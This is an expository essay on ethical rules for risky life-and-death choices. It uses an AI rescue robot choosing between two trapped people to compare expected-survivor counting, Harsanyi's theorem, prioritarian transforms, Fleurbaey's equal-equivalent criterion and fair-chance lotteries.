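# Guaranteed survivors, survival chances and fairness in an AI's decision rule

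## A two-person rescue case and the terms it needs

Social risk evaluation is the part of ethics and welfare economics that deals with choices affecting who may live or die, such as whether a government builds a levee or how a hospital allocates too few ventilators. A person's *survival chance* under an option is the probability, given the decision-maker's information, that the person survives if the decision-maker takes that option. To choose between options, the decision-maker needs a rule for combining these chances, and economists and philosophers have argued about the right rule since the 1960s.

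Software now produces estimates of this kind too. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) describes a motion planner for automated vehicles that estimates risk from each road user's perspective, using only what the vehicle perceives. In its simulations, a vehicle that took on 7.5 to 8.7 per cent more risk could lower the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much one person's gain in safety counts against another's loss, which has to be settled before the vehicle reaches the junction.

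### Ann, Ben and four options

Suppose an AI-controlled rescue robot reaches a collapsed building with Ann and Ben inside. It has time to dig out only one of them. It could choose Ann (*Named*) or flip a fair coin to decide whom to dig out (*Coin*). It could instead jack up the slab that pins them both, which frees both if the jack holds and kills both if it slips (*Together*). Or it could push a separate air line through to each of them, with each line working or failing independently of the other (*Separate*). The jack holds with probability *q*, and each air line works with probability *r*.

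| Named | Probability | Ann | Ben | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only state | 1 | lives | dies | 1 |
| Overall | | chance 1 | chance 0 | expected number 1; probability of nobody 0 |

| Coin | Probability | Ann | Ben | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.5 | lives | dies | 1 |
| Tails | 0.5 | dies | lives | 1 |
| Overall | | chance 0.5 | chance 0.5 | expected number 1; probability of nobody 0 |

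| Together | Probability | Ann | Ben | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack holds | *q* | lives | lives | 2 |
| Jack slips | 1 − *q* | dies | dies | 0 |
| Overall | | chance *q* | chance *q* | expected number 2*q*; probability of nobody 1 − *q* |

| Separate | Probability | Ann | Ben | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both lines work | *r*² | lives | lives | 2 |
| Only Ann's works | *r*(1 − *r*) | lives | dies | 1 |
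| Only Ben's works | *r*(1 − *r*) | dies | lives | 1 |
| Neither works | (1 − *r*)² | dies | dies | 0 |
| Overall | | chance *r* | chance *r* | expected number 2*r*; probability of nobody (1 − *r*)² |

Ann and Ben are alike in every other relevant way. Neither is younger, more to blame, or a parent. Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli (2009), in *Shared destinies and the measurement of social risk equity*, call a society homogeneous when exposure to risk is the only relevant difference between its members, and most of the literature makes the same assumption.

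Earlier papers also use two-person cases. In *Equity Axioms for Public Risks* (1984), Peter Fishburn asks how to spread a fixed number of expected deaths over the four possible life-and-death results for two people. *Evaluating life or death prospects* (2012) starts with two people who face independent risks, as in Separate. Gajdos and Maurin present the other three options in *Unequal Uncertainties and Uncertain Inequalities* (2004), with incomes of 1 and 0 in place of life and death. They take these options from a 1997 paper by Ben Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler.

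With only two people, the "Overall" rows lose very little information. Each person's chance of death and the probability of each possible number of deaths are enough to work out the probability of every result for Ann and Ben. This fails in larger groups. Gajdos and colleagues construct three shift rotas for five factory workers. Each worker's risk is the same under all three, and so is the probability of any given number of deaths, but the rotas differ in who would die alone and who would die with others. Anyone who cares about that difference needs a case with more than two people.

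### The guarantee intuition

Many people think an option that guarantees one survivor is better than a gamble that may leave none. This is the *guarantee intuition*, and it has a weaker and a stronger version.

The weak form applies when options have the same number of expected survivors. When *q* is 0.5, Named, Coin and Together each have one expected survivor, but the weak form ranks Together last because it has an even chance of killing both people. A person can hold this view without accepting fewer expected survivors.

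The strong form keeps the same ranking even when the gamble saves more people on average. If *q* is 0.9, Together has 1.8 expected survivors, compared with 1 for the certain option. Each of the two people has a 90% chance of living, and there is a 10% chance that nobody survives. Someone who still chooses the certain survivor accepts 0.8 fewer expected survivors to remove the 10% chance that everyone dies.

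The weak form is close to a lifeboat case from Gajdos and colleagues. Four passengers are on a sinking boat, and the lifeboat is built for two. The skipper can hold a lottery for the two places, or let all four board and accept an even chance that the overloaded lifeboat sinks and everyone dies. Either way, each passenger's chance of death is one half and the expected number of deaths is two. The paper describes three attitudes to the choice. Somebody who wants to avoid catastrophes prefers the lottery, somebody who thinks it more equitable for people to share a fate prefers that all four board, and somebody who looks only at expected deaths is indifferent. Someone with the guarantee intuition would choose the lottery, but a reasonable person might take a different attitude.

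There is some evidence that it is common. The technical note *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* reports that a majority preferred the certain loss of one unidentified life among *N* people to an independent 1/*N* risk of death for each of them. With *N* equal to 2, this would be a preference for Coin over Separate at *r* = 0.5. When *N* is large, though, the probability that everybody dies is close to zero, and the certain option mainly rules out several deaths instead of one. The result is therefore more direct evidence of a general dislike of spread in the number of deaths than of a special concern for the last survivor.

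### Two meanings of "guaranteed survivor"

Under Named, a particular person is certain to live, whereas under Coin it is certain that somebody will live, but no particular person is certain to. The phrase "one guaranteed survivor" fits both options, so the two meanings are easy to confuse.

Named and Coin have the same expected number of survivors, and neither risks losing everyone. They differ only in each person's chance of survival, which is 1 for one and 0 for the other under Named, and 0.5 for each under Coin. A preference for Coin over Named is therefore about fairness between Ann and Ben.

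Gajdos and colleagues give a larger example with the same structure. A hurricane may destroy one of two cities, each with fifty residents, and is equally likely to hit either. The government can spend its whole emergency budget on one city or split it between them. Say the hurricane has a 40 per cent chance of striking. If the government protects only the first city, its residents face no risk and the second city's residents face a 20 per cent risk. If it splits the money, everyone faces a 10 per cent risk. Either way, there is a 20 per cent chance that exactly fifty people die, so the government is only deciding who bears the risk. Gajdos and colleagues conclude that splitting is better on grounds of equity.

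When *q* = 0.5, Ann and Ben each have a 0.5 chance of survival under both Coin and Together, so neither has worse odds than the other. The options differ in the probability that nobody survives, which is 0 under Coin and 0.5 under Together. Equality, if it matters here, favors Together, which always leaves Ann and Ben equally well off, alive or dead, while Coin always leaves one alive and one dead. Gajdos and Maurin note that this could lead someone to prefer Together. A person who prefers Coin here needs a reason other than equality.

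Comparing Named with Together mixes the two concerns, because the options differ in both the spread of chances and the probability of losing everyone. Someone's intuition about that pair is hard to interpret until they have also said what they think about Coin.

### The vocabulary of the rules

A *chance-based* rule (*ex ante* in the literature) depends only on the list of individual survival chances. An *outcome-based* rule (*ex post*) assigns a value to each possible final outcome and averages those values, weighted by probability. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026), a paper on where to place shared facilities, expresses this contrast in two formulas. The first, max E[*c*], is the highest expected cost that any individual faces. The second, E[max *c*], is the expected cost to whoever turns out worst off. If death has a cost of 1 and survival a cost of 0, then under Coin max E[*c*] is 0.5,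 but E[max *c*] is 1 because somebody dies however the coin lands. Both are 0.5 under Together at *q* = 0.5, and both are 1 under Named.

So the chance-based formula ranks Coin equal to Together, and the outcome-based formula ranks Coin equal to Named. Gajdos and Maurin find the same pattern in the two approaches generally, and they regard it as a defect in each.

A *concave transform* is a function under which each further unit adds less than the one before. The square root is the standard example. The square root of 0.25 is 0.5, so a 25% survival chance counts for half as much as certain survival. The effect depends on the function's input. If the input is the number of survivors instead of each person's chance, the first survivor counts for 1 and the second adds only 0.41. The result then depends only on the total, regardless of whose chance is low.

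*Leximin* is the rule of choosing the option that is best for the worst-placed person, breaking ties by the second worst-placed, and so on. In an example from *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026), two patients, one frail and one strong, need the same ventilator, which multiplies the recipient's survival chance by a fixed factor. If their chances are 0.2 and 0.6 and the factor is 1.5, treating the strong patient gives chances of 0.2 and 0.9, or 1.1 expected survivors. Treating the frail patient gives 0.3 and 0.6, or 0.9 expected survivors. Leximin picks the frail patient because 0.3 is more than 0.2, regardless of the loss of 0.2 expected survivors.

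*Correlation* between people's fates is the extent to which they live or die together. It does not affect anyone's own survival chance, but it can greatly change the probability that nobody survives. When each of the two people has a 0.5 chance of surviving, that probability is 0 under Coin (their fates are opposite), 0.25 under Separate (independent) and 0.5 under Together (identical). A chance-based rule must rank the three options equally, because each person's chance is the same in all of them.

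The correlation may also be the hardest number to estimate in practice. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (Blanchet, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three buildings in an earthquake zone and enough resources to make two of them perfectly safe. Fully protecting two leaves exactly two standing. Spreading the resources evenly gives each building a two in three chance of surviving, but the number left standing then depends on how the collapses are linked, and planners may be unable to estimate the geology that determines this. The probability of losing all three would be 1 in 27 if the collapses were independent, 1 in 3 if the buildings stood or fell together, and zero if exactly one always fell. An AI could estimate each building's chance correctly and still not know which of these situations it was in.

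### The switching point

The *switching point* lets us compare rules that use different formulas. It is the value of *q* above which a rule ranks Together ahead of an option with one certain survivor. The rule that counts expected survivors ranks Together ahead when 2*q* is greater than 1, so its switching point is 0.5.

A rule with a switching point of 0.75 accepts up to a one in four chance of losing both people in exchange for a chance to save both. A rule needs a switching point above 0.5 to reproduce the weak form of the guarantee intuition, and above 0.9 to reproduce the strong form at *q* = 0.9. A rule with a switching point of 1 would never prefer a gamble to the certain survivor, however favourable the odds.

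Named and Coin each have one certain survivor, so a rule may have two switching points, one against each option. The two points are the same if the rule ranks Named and Coin equally. If it ranks Coin above Named, any *q* high enough to beat Coin also beats Named, so the switching point against Named is no higher than the one against Coin.

### The main positions

Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, sorts the field into three camps. Utilitarians maximise the sum of expected well-being, which in a rescue means the expected number of survivors. New York State's 2015 ventilator guidelines, which Echenique and colleagues quote, come close to this because their primary goal is to save the most lives. Ex ante egalitarians want individual prospects to be more equal, often citing Peter Diamond's 1967 argument that tossing a fair coin for a prize is better than simply giving it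 to one person. In a rescue, they apply a concave transform to each person's chance of survival, and leximin on those chances is the extreme version. Ex post egalitarians apply their concern for equality to each final outcome, then average over the outcomes.

Other positions do not fit neatly into these camps. *Catastrophe avoidance* is risk aversion about the number of deaths, so a small chance of losing everyone counts for more than its share of expected deaths. Ralph Keeney's *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) shows that it conflicts with equalising individual risks. Gajdos and Maurin defend rules that lie strictly between a chance-based and an outcome-based evaluation. Fleurbaey replaces each final outcome with the level of well-being that would be just as good if everyone had it, then averages those levels. Echenique and colleagues let the rule vary, giving more priority to the worst-off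 in good times and more weight to the total in a crisis.

These camps often criticise one another by appealing to two conditions. The *unanimity condition*, or ex ante Pareto, holds that if everyone has a better prospect under one option than under another, the first is better, so giving two people survival chances of 0.6 each is better than giving them 0.5 each. *State dominance* holds that if one option's result is at least as good as another's however the world turns out, the first option is at least as good. Both conditions seem hard to deny, but by John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, as Fleurbaey presents it, a rule that respects unanimity and maximises expected social value must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, which leaves no room for a preference for equality. That theorem covers every degree of well-being. When the only outcomes are life and death, there is more room to satisfy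 chance-based and outcome-based aims together, according to *Evaluating life or death prospects*.

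## Counting expected survivors and weighting people's final outcomes

The simplest rule for the robot is to choose the option with the most expected survivors. Its switching point of 0.5 conflicts with both forms of the guarantee intuition. At *q* = 0.5 the rule ranks the two options equally, whereas the weak form favours the certain survivor, and at *q* = 0.9 the rule chooses the gamble.

### The view from either place

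The best argument for counting is based on what someone would want if they did not know whether they were Ann or Ben and had an equal chance of being either. Under Named they have a half chance of being Ann, who lives, and a half chance of being Ben, who dies, so their survival chance is 0.5. Under Coin it is also 0.5, under Together it is *q*, and under Separate it is *r*. In every case it is the average of the two people's chances, which is the expected number of survivors divided by two. So the option with the most expected survivors always gives this person the best chance of living. If *q* is 0.9, a robot that requires one certain survivor cuts that chance from 90 per cent to 50 per cent.

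This ignorance is often real. When a city council writes the robot's rule before any building has collapsed, the residents it is choosing for don't know which of them will be under a slab, or in which position. If they care only about their own survival, they should all want the rule that counts expected survivors.

However, the argument doesn't answer an objection from Ben. Once everyone knows that he is Ben, he has no chance of survival under Named, and he might reasonably say that an average over two places is no comfort to the person in the worse one. The argument also leaves out the thought behind the guarantee intuition. Someone who looks only at their own chance of survival has no reason to care whether the other person dies in the same accident or a different one, so the argument can't persuade anyone who thinks the loss of everybody is bad over and above the loss of each person.

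### Harsanyi's theorem, with a proof for two people

Harsanyi's 1955 theorem supports the same rule without requiring anyone to imagine being someone else. It assumes that expected utility measures how good a prospect is for each person, and that the evaluator assigns a social value to every final outcome and ranks options by their expected social value. It also assumes the unanimity condition, which says that an option is better if it gives everyone a better prospect. It follows that the social value of an outcome must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant. Bovens (2014), in *Concerns for the Poorly Off in Ordering Risky Prospects*, points out that the theorem does not make the weights equal and that scholars still argue about how to interpret it.

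The proof for Ann and Ben is short. Let an outcome have the value 0 if neither survives and 1 if both do. These numbers only set the scale, which never affects which option has the higher expected value. Ann and Ben are alike in every relevant way, so an outcome with one survivor has the same value, *b*, whichever of them survives.

Coin always leaves one survivor, so it is worth *b*. Together is worth *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 0 = *q*. A rule of this kind therefore ranks Together ahead exactly when *q* is greater than *b*. Each person's survival chance is 0.5 under Coin and *q* under Together, so unanimity requires Together when *q* is above 0.5 and Coin when it is below.

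Now suppose *b* is 0.7 and *q* is 0.6. The rule picks Coin because 0.7 is more than 0.6, although Ann and Ben would each have a 60 per cent chance under Together and have only 50 per cent under Coin. If *b* is 0.25 and *q* is 0.4, the rule picks Together, and each person's chance drops from 50 per cent to 40. For any *b* other than 0.5, the rule chooses the option that is worse for both people whenever *q* is between *b* and 0.5. So *b* must be 0.5. The value of an outcome is then half the number of survivors, so maximising expected value means maximising expected survivors.

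The proof also shows how unequal weights arise. If Ann's survival alone is worth *a* and Ben's alone is worth *c*, Coin is worth (*a* + *c*)/2, and by the same reasoning *a* + *c* must equal 1. The value of an outcome is then a weighted sum, with *a* added if Ann lives and *c* added if Ben lives. Treating the two equally makes each weight 0.5.

I've been calling *b* the value of one survivor, but it is also the rule's switching point.

 

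Named is also worth *b*, so the same point applies to both options with a certain survivor. An expected-value rule of this kind that reproduces either form of the guarantee intuition therefore needs a *b* above 0.5, and it will sometimes choose an option that gives both people a worse chance. Philosophers disagree about whether unanimity of this sort should bind a rescuer, but the rule's conflict with it follows from the arithmetic.

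### A concave transform on each person's outcome

Counting survivors treats a person's death as the loss of one unit, whoever dies and however badly off they were. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Ex post prioritarianism, the outcome-based version of their view, applies a concave transform such as the square root to each person's well-being in a possible final outcome, adds up the results, and averages these totals over the possible outcomes. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz and the legal scholar Matthew Adler have defended this approach.

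The transform makes no difference in this case, even though one might expect a rule that gives extra weight to the badly off to support the guarantee intuition. The dead are as badly off as anyone in the case can be, so such a rule might seem to count especially heavily against an outcome in which everybody is dead.

To see why, call the transform *g*, and let death be level 0 and survival level 1. A person with survival chance *p* contributes *p* × *g*(1) + (1 − *p*) × *g*(0) to the expected total, which equals *g*(0) + *p* × [*g*(1) − *g*(0)]. The first term and the bracket are the same for everybody, and the bracket is positive. When we add up these contributions, only the sum of the survival chances varies between options, and that sum is the expected number of survivors. The shape of *g* between 0 and 1 has no effect because everyone's final level is either 0 or 1.

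A more extreme transform doesn't help. If *g* assigns −100 to a death and 1 to a survival, Coin is worth −99 because it always produces one of each. Together at *q* = 0.5 has an even chance of 2 or −200, which also averages −99. The switching point stays at 0.5 however large the penalty for death is, because the same penalty applies to every death, including the one that Coin guarantees.

In *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction* (2013), Adler, Hammitt and Treich derive the general result in a model where people may also differ in wealth. When wealth is equal, the value of raising someone's survival chance by a given amount does not depend on the starting chance. Raising it from 5 to 15 per cent counts as much as raising it from 85 to 95. The rule therefore gives no extra weight to equalising survival chances or to rescuing people who are almost certain to die without help.

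The rule also lacks catastrophe avoidance. Adler and colleagues compare two policies for *N* people and *N* states of the world. Under one policy exactly one person dies in every state, and under the other all *N* die in a single state and nobody dies in the rest. If the states are equally likely, the rule ranks the two policies equally. With *N* = 2, the policies are Coin and Together at *q* = 0.5.

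### Injuries, years and wealth

The collapse happens only when there are exactly two levels of well-being. Suppose instead that Ann and Ben will both survive, and that the robot's choice affects how many years each has left. One way of lifting the slab leaves Ann with 36 years and Ben with 1, and another leaves each of them with 16. Counting years favours the unequal result, 37 to 32. If we add the square roots of the years, the unequal result scores 6 + 1 = 7 and the equal one scores 4 + 4 = 8, so the transform reverses the choice. The shape of the curve also matters for injuries, since a serious injury leaves somebody between death and full health.

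Differences in wealth also make the transform matter again. In the model of Adler and colleagues, a richer person has more well-being to lose by dying but a weaker claim to priority. Suppose a rich person has a well-being of 4 if alive, a poor person has 1, and both have 0 if dead. A plain sum of well-being gives the rich person's survival four times as much weight. The square root reduces this to twice as much, so a rule designed to favour the badly off would still rescue the rich person first. The order can reverse if some value remains after death, for instance through a bequest. If each person's level after death is half their level in life and the transform is −1/*x*, saving the poor person counts four times as much.

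Prioritarians can reply to the collapse that their view concerns how much a benefit matters given how well off the recipient is in the final outcome, not how chances are spread or whether deaths coincide. If two people die, neither is worse off for having died on the same day as the other, so the coincidence gives no reason for extra weight. This seems right as a defence of prioritarianism. It also means that somebody with the guarantee intuition can't derive it from giving extra weight to people who end up badly off. A developer who uses a square root in the robot's valuation of each casualty does not change any of its choices between Ann and Ben.

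### How much caution a rescuer may add

When well-being comes in degrees, the per-person transform has its own drawback. Suppose an operation on Ann and Ben has an even chance of giving both of them 36 years and an even chance of killing both, while the alternative gives each of them 16 years for certain. Suppose too that years measure how good the result is for each person, so both would prefer the gamble's 18 expected years. The square-root rule scores the gamble at 6 and the certain option at 8, so it selects the option that neither of them prefers, even though they end up equal whatever happens.

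Fleurbaey regards this as extreme and hard to justify. Concern about inequality might excuse departing from what people want for themselves, but no inequality can arise here, so the transform only adds risk aversion that neither person has. Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve similarly argue that if a gamble and a certain result are equally good for someone, judged by that person's fully informed and rational self-interest, a planner has strong reason not to rank the certain result higher.

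Bovens disagrees. He thinks it is permissible, though not obligatory, to be more careful with other people's lives than they would be themselves. Someone who gambles for themselves and loses can take responsibility for the loss, but a good person finds it much harder to get over losing a gamble made for someone else. This argument rests on how decision-makers feel after things go wrong, so it has less force for a rule that a council adopts in advance and a machine carries out.

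Bovens also expresses this caution as a formula. It takes the certain level of well-being that the planner considers as good as each person's gamble, then averages these levels across people. With the square root, a survival chance of *p* is worth *p*², so Named scores 0.5, Coin scores 0.25 and Together scores *q*². Together therefore beats Named when *q* is above about 0.71, but beats Coin when *q* is above only 0.5. The formula reproduces the guarantee intuition when a particular person is certain to live, but not when it is only certain that somebody will. It also ranks Named, which protects Ann from all risk by leaving Ben with no chance, above Coin.

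### Fleurbaey's equal equivalent

Fleurbaey wants a rule that cares about inequality in final outcomes but leaves people's own attitudes to risk alone when they share the same fate. His proposal, the *expected equally distributed equivalent*, gives each possible outcome the level of well-being that would be just as good if everybody had it, and averages those levels by probability. With a concave transform φ and *n* people, the level for an outcome is

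*e* = φ⁻¹( [φ(*u*₁) + … + φ(*u*ₙ)] / *n* )

where *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the individual levels of well-being and φ⁻¹ undoes the transform. If φ is the square root, φ⁻¹ is the square. The outcome with 36 years for Ann and 1 for Ben has an average square root of 3.5, so it is as good as 12.25 years each. The operation is worth 36 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, for an average of 18, which beats the certain 16. The final squaring has removed the unwanted caution.

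The argument for the criterion starts from three conditions. First, the evaluator must respect a form of state dominance when ranking any two options. Second, if everyone is certain to end up better off under one option, that option is better. Third, the evaluator must respect unanimity, but only when people share exactly the same fate in every state. Fleurbaey argues that in such cases the population is like a single person taking a risk, and there is no good reason to override what that person would want.

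These conditions determine the form of the rule. By dominance, an option's value does not change when each of its possible outcomes is replaced with the equal distribution that is just as good. Everyone is then equally well off in each state, so the restricted unanimity condition applies and ranks options by each person's expected well-being, which is the expected value of *e*. Fleurbaey does not have to assume that the evaluator maximises an expected value, because this follows from how individuals value shared risks.

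Fleurbaey does not apply unanimity when people's fates are unequal, because he thinks agreement in those cases depends on ignorance of the outcome. Under Coin, Ann and Ben each have a 0.5 chance of survival, but an observer already knows that one will live and the other will die. If Ann and Ben knew how the coin would land, they would want different things. Diamond objects that a coin toss is fairer than picking Ann. Fleurbaey sets this objection aside by assuming that the description of each outcome already includes whatever matters about how it came about.

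### One survivor is worth a quarter

With the square root, an outcome in the rescue case is worth 1 if both people survive and 0 if neither does. If one survives, the average square root is 0.5, which is squared to give 0.25. Bovens makes the same calculation for three prospects that match Named, Coin and Together at *q* = 0.5, and gets 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. For Separate, the value is *r*² + 0.25 × 2*r*(1 − *r*), or 0.375 when *r* is 0.5.

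| Option, with *q* = *r* = 0.5 | Expected survivors | Probability that nobody survives | Probability that somebody dies | Fleurbaey's value (square root) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Coin | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Separate | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Together | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The value rises with the probability of losing everyone. The switching point is 0.25, so the rule ranks Together above a certain survivor even when the chance that nobody survives is almost 75 per cent. At *q* = 0.3 it accepts 0.6 expected survivors in place of one. This reverses the guarantee intuition, and a different concave transform would not fix it. Under any such function, a level of 0.5 for everyone is worth at least as much as one life and one death, so *b* cannot exceed 0.5. Stronger concern for the badly off only lowers *b*.

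Fleurbaey also describes a family of rules that put fixed weights on the worst-off and better-off positions in each outcome. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, an outcome with one survivor is worth 1/3, because only the better-off position contributes any value. The most extreme rule in the family ranks options first by the expected well-being of whoever turns out worst off. That is 0 under Coin, since somebody always dies, and *q* under Together, so this rule favors Together at *q* = 0.01.

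This happens because one certain survivor also means one certain death, and no outcome here is more unequal than one life and one death. Fleurbaey accepts this consequence. He finds it especially intuitive that a hazard sure to kill someone is less acceptable than one with a good chance of killing nobody. He thinks people are drawn to the opposite view, catastrophe avoidance, because they worry that a disaster to one generation may prevent later ones from existing. That worry may explain some reactions to large disasters, but it explains the reaction to Ann and Ben less convincingly, since no later generation depends on what happens to them.

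The rule does serve fairness in one respect. Adler and colleagues show that it favours more equal survival chances when people's risks are independent. If one air line gives Ann a 0.9 chance of survival and the other gives Ben 0.1, the square-root version assigns a value of 0.295, compared with 0.375 if each has a 0.5 chance. But equal chances also raise the probability that nobody survives from 9 to 25 per cent. When risks are independent and the expected number of survivors is fixed, making people's chances more equal makes it less certain that anyone will survive.

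### Why bystanders change the answer

An evaluator who counts survivors or uses ex post prioritarianism can ignore people whom the choice does not affect. Fleurbaey's criterion doesn't allow this, which he considers its most serious drawback.

Part of the dependence is intended. Suppose Ben will live if a coin lands heads, and the robot can arrange for Ann to live on heads or on tails. Her chance is 0.5 either way, and nothing changes for Ben. The criterion still favours heads for Ann, because then they both live or both die. If Ben lived on tails instead, it would favour tails for Ann. As Bovens notes, anyone who cares about inequality within each final outcome must accept this, since that inequality depends on who lives or dies together.

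It is harder to accept when the other person faces no risk. Suppose Bob is guaranteed a well-being of 2, and Ann can choose between a guaranteed 2 and an even chance of 5 or 0. The gamble has an expected value of 2.5 for her and doesn't affect Bob. If only Ann counted, she should take it. Once Bob is included, the square-root version gives the gamble a value of about 1.92 and the guaranteed option a value of 2, so Ann should decline.

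The same effect occurs in the collapsed building case. Suppose the evaluator also includes a firefighter standing safely outside. One death now leaves two of three people alive, which is worth 4/9, and two deaths leave one of three alive, which is worth 1/9. The switching point rises from 0.25 to 0.375. At *q* = 0.3, the robot should use the jack if only Ann and Ben count, but should save one of them for certain if the firefighter counts too. With *n* people in total, all safe except Ann and Ben, the switching point is (2*n* − 3)/(4*n* − 4). It is 0.47 for ten people and approaches 0.5 as *n* grows. A robot that included the whole city would therefore behave almost exactly as if it were counting expected survivors. Its designers would have to decide whom to include before they knew what the rule recommended.

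Fleurbaey raises the problem for past generations, who no longer face any risk. Counting their well-being makes choices about the future depend on how well the dead once lived, while ignoring it makes the evaluation depend on when it is made. He also proves that the problem has no easy solution. Suppose we require that a group's unanimous interest decides whenever its members share a risk and everyone else is unaffected and safe. Together with dominance, this requirement means the evaluator must use a weighted sum of expected utilities, which rules out any concern about inequality. The result needs weaker assumptions than Harsanyi's theorem.

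Fleurbaey thinks there is probably no easy answer, but he offers some considerations that soften the challenge. It may be reasonable to avoid risks that could leave future people worse off than their ancestors, much as principles of sustainability require. When one person is certain to be safe, the evaluator also knows something about the final distribution, for example that the worst-off person cannot end up above that person's level. Leaving out the dead would rarely cause inconsistent plans in practice, because few choices affect only later generations. And a ranking of outcomes doesn't settle what to do when the only way to prevent unequal results is to make everyone miserable. The comparison with sustainability has some appeal for a society deciding what to leave behind, but it gives the robot no obvious reason to choose differently because a firefighter is safe outside.

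## Giving more weight to people with low survival chances

Ben has no chance of survival under Named. Unlike the outcome-based rules, ex ante prioritarianism counts this as a reason to toss a coin instead. It applies a concave function to each person's survival chance, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total. A gain of ten percentage points therefore adds more to the total for someone who will probably die than for someone who will probably live.

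The usual version of the rule transforms each person's expected well-being. In *Identified Person “Bias” as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*, the philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson applies the rule only to chances of survival and of similar goods, such as avoiding paralysis, and allows chances of income to be treated differently. The two versions give the same result for Ann and Ben because they would be equally well off if they lived.

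### How much priority

Economists often use a family of transforms named after Anthony Atkinson, who developed it to measure income inequality. A single parameter γ, which is zero or more, sets the strength of the priority:

*f*(*p*) = *p*¹⁻ᵞ / (1 − γ) when γ is not 1, and *f*(*p*) = ln *p* when γ is 1.

A small gain in survival chance counts in proportion to 1/*p*ᵞ, where *p* is the person's current chance. If γ is 0, all gains count equally and the rule ranks options by expected survivors. If γ is 0.5, *f* is twice the square root of *p*, and the factor of 2 doesn't affect the ranking. A small gain to somebody with a chance of 0.25 then counts twice as much as the same gain to somebody almost certain to live. If γ is 1, *f* is the logarithm and the gain counts four times as much. As γ grows without limit, the rule approaches leximin.

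Adding the logarithms of people's survival chances ranks options in the same order as multiplying the chances. If anyone has no chance, the product is zero, so the logarithmic rule ranks that option below every option that gives everybody some chance, however small. The same holds for every γ above 1.

### Ahmed, Bogart and the single kidney

Stefánsson's *In defence of Pigou-Dalton for chances* opens with two men who are alike except in how likely they are to die. Ahmed has a 0.5 chance of surviving the next year, and Bogart has a 0.667 chance. A rescuer can raise one man's chance by 0.1. Helping Ahmed gives 0.6 and 0.667, and helping Bogart gives 0.5 and 0.767, so there are 1.267 expected survivors either way. Stefánsson would help Ahmed. The rescuer could tell Bogart that his claim is weaker because he is already more likely to live, but would have nothing similar to tell Ahmed. Helping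 Ahmed also scores higher under the square-root rule, with a total of 1.591 against 1.583, and under any other strictly concave transform.

The principle behind this judgement is *weak Pigou–Dalton for chances*. If two people differ only in their chances, it is better to raise the lower chance than to raise the higher one by the same amount, provided the lower chance does not overtake the higher. Matthew Adler defends a parallel principle for well-being, arguing that people who are worse off have stronger claims to help, and Stefánsson thinks this is just as plausible for survival chances. The principle is deliberately limited and does not apply when one person could gain more than the other, or when one would have a better life after surviving.

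Even here, fairness and the guarantee intuition conflict slightly. If the two men's risks are independent, helping Ahmed leaves a 13.3 per cent chance that nobody survives, compared with 11.7 per cent after helping Bogart. Stefánsson doesn't offer the principle as a complete theory, so other considerations could outweigh it.

In his second example, Annabelle and Beatrice both need a kidney and the hospital has only one. It can give the kidney to Annabelle or toss a coin, which is the choice between Named and Coin. Economists associate this comparison with Diamond's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), a short comment on Harsanyi's theorem. With equal weights, Harsanyi's weighted sum gives the same total whichever woman gets the kidney, so a lottery between them can't raise it. Yet tossing the coin seems fairer. A rescuer who tossed a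 coin can tell Ben that he had the same chance as Ann, but one who chose Ann outright can't explain to him why he got no chance.

Eyal, in *Against Fair Chances*, rejects this reasoning. He argues that fairness doesn't apply directly to prospects and risks, and that equalizing them has no value in itself. If Ben loses the toss, he dies, just as he would have under Named. Stefánsson replies, in effect, that having had a chance can be good for a person even if nothing comes of it. *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances* offers some indirect support by arguing that a single thesis about the value of chances helps to explain both the appeal of lotteries and Ellsberg's paradox, in which people prefer bets with known odds. But Eyal could accept this explanation of why people value chances and still deny that chances are good for them.

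### The trapped miner and the price of priority

Stefánsson also applies the idea to a mine that has collapsed on one miner. Without a rescue he will die, and with one he would have a 0.98 chance of surviving his working life. The money for the rescue could instead raise the survival chance of each of 100 other miners from 0.98 to 0.9898. Either use of the money adds 0.98 expected survivors, and Stefánsson would rescue the trapped miner.

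Giving priority to people with low survival chances leads to this conclusion in small steps. We can divide the rescue into 100 gains of 0.98 percentage points and match each with the equal gain to one of the other miners. In every pair, the trapped miner starts from the lower chance, so his gain is worth more. Moving from the pairs to the whole rescue requires a further, weak assumption about adding up benefits. If we value each survival chance at its square root, the rescue is worth 0.99 and the safety measures are worth 0.49.

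The parameter γ also determines how many expected lives the rule would give up to help people with low survival chances. Taking one person from certain death to certain survival counts as much as adding 1/(1 − γ) expected survivors among people who are already almost safe. That number is 2 for the square root (γ = 0.5) and 4 when γ is 0.75.

Stefánsson counts a limited exchange rate as an advantage. The philosopher Johann Frick compares the miners' claims one at a time instead of adding them up, so on fairness alone the trapped miner would outweigh 10 million others who could each gain ten percentage points. Frick has to appeal to a separate concern for well-being to avoid that result. Norman Daniels uses the concentration of risk only to break ties. Under the square-root rule, rescuing the trapped miner for certain is worth 1, which is more than raising 100 miners' survival chances from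 0.8 to 0.81 (0.557) but far less than raising 10 million miners' chances from 0.8 to 0.9 (more than 540,000).

The logarithm fails this test. It gives infinite value to raising one person's chance of survival from zero, so the trapped miner would outweigh the 10 million. A programmer could avoid the infinity by setting a small minimum chance, but the results would depend heavily on the minimum chosen. Raising a person's chance to certainty is worth 6.9 on the logarithmic scale if it starts at one in a thousand, and 13.8 if it starts at one in a million. A robot probably couldn't tell those two starting chances apart.

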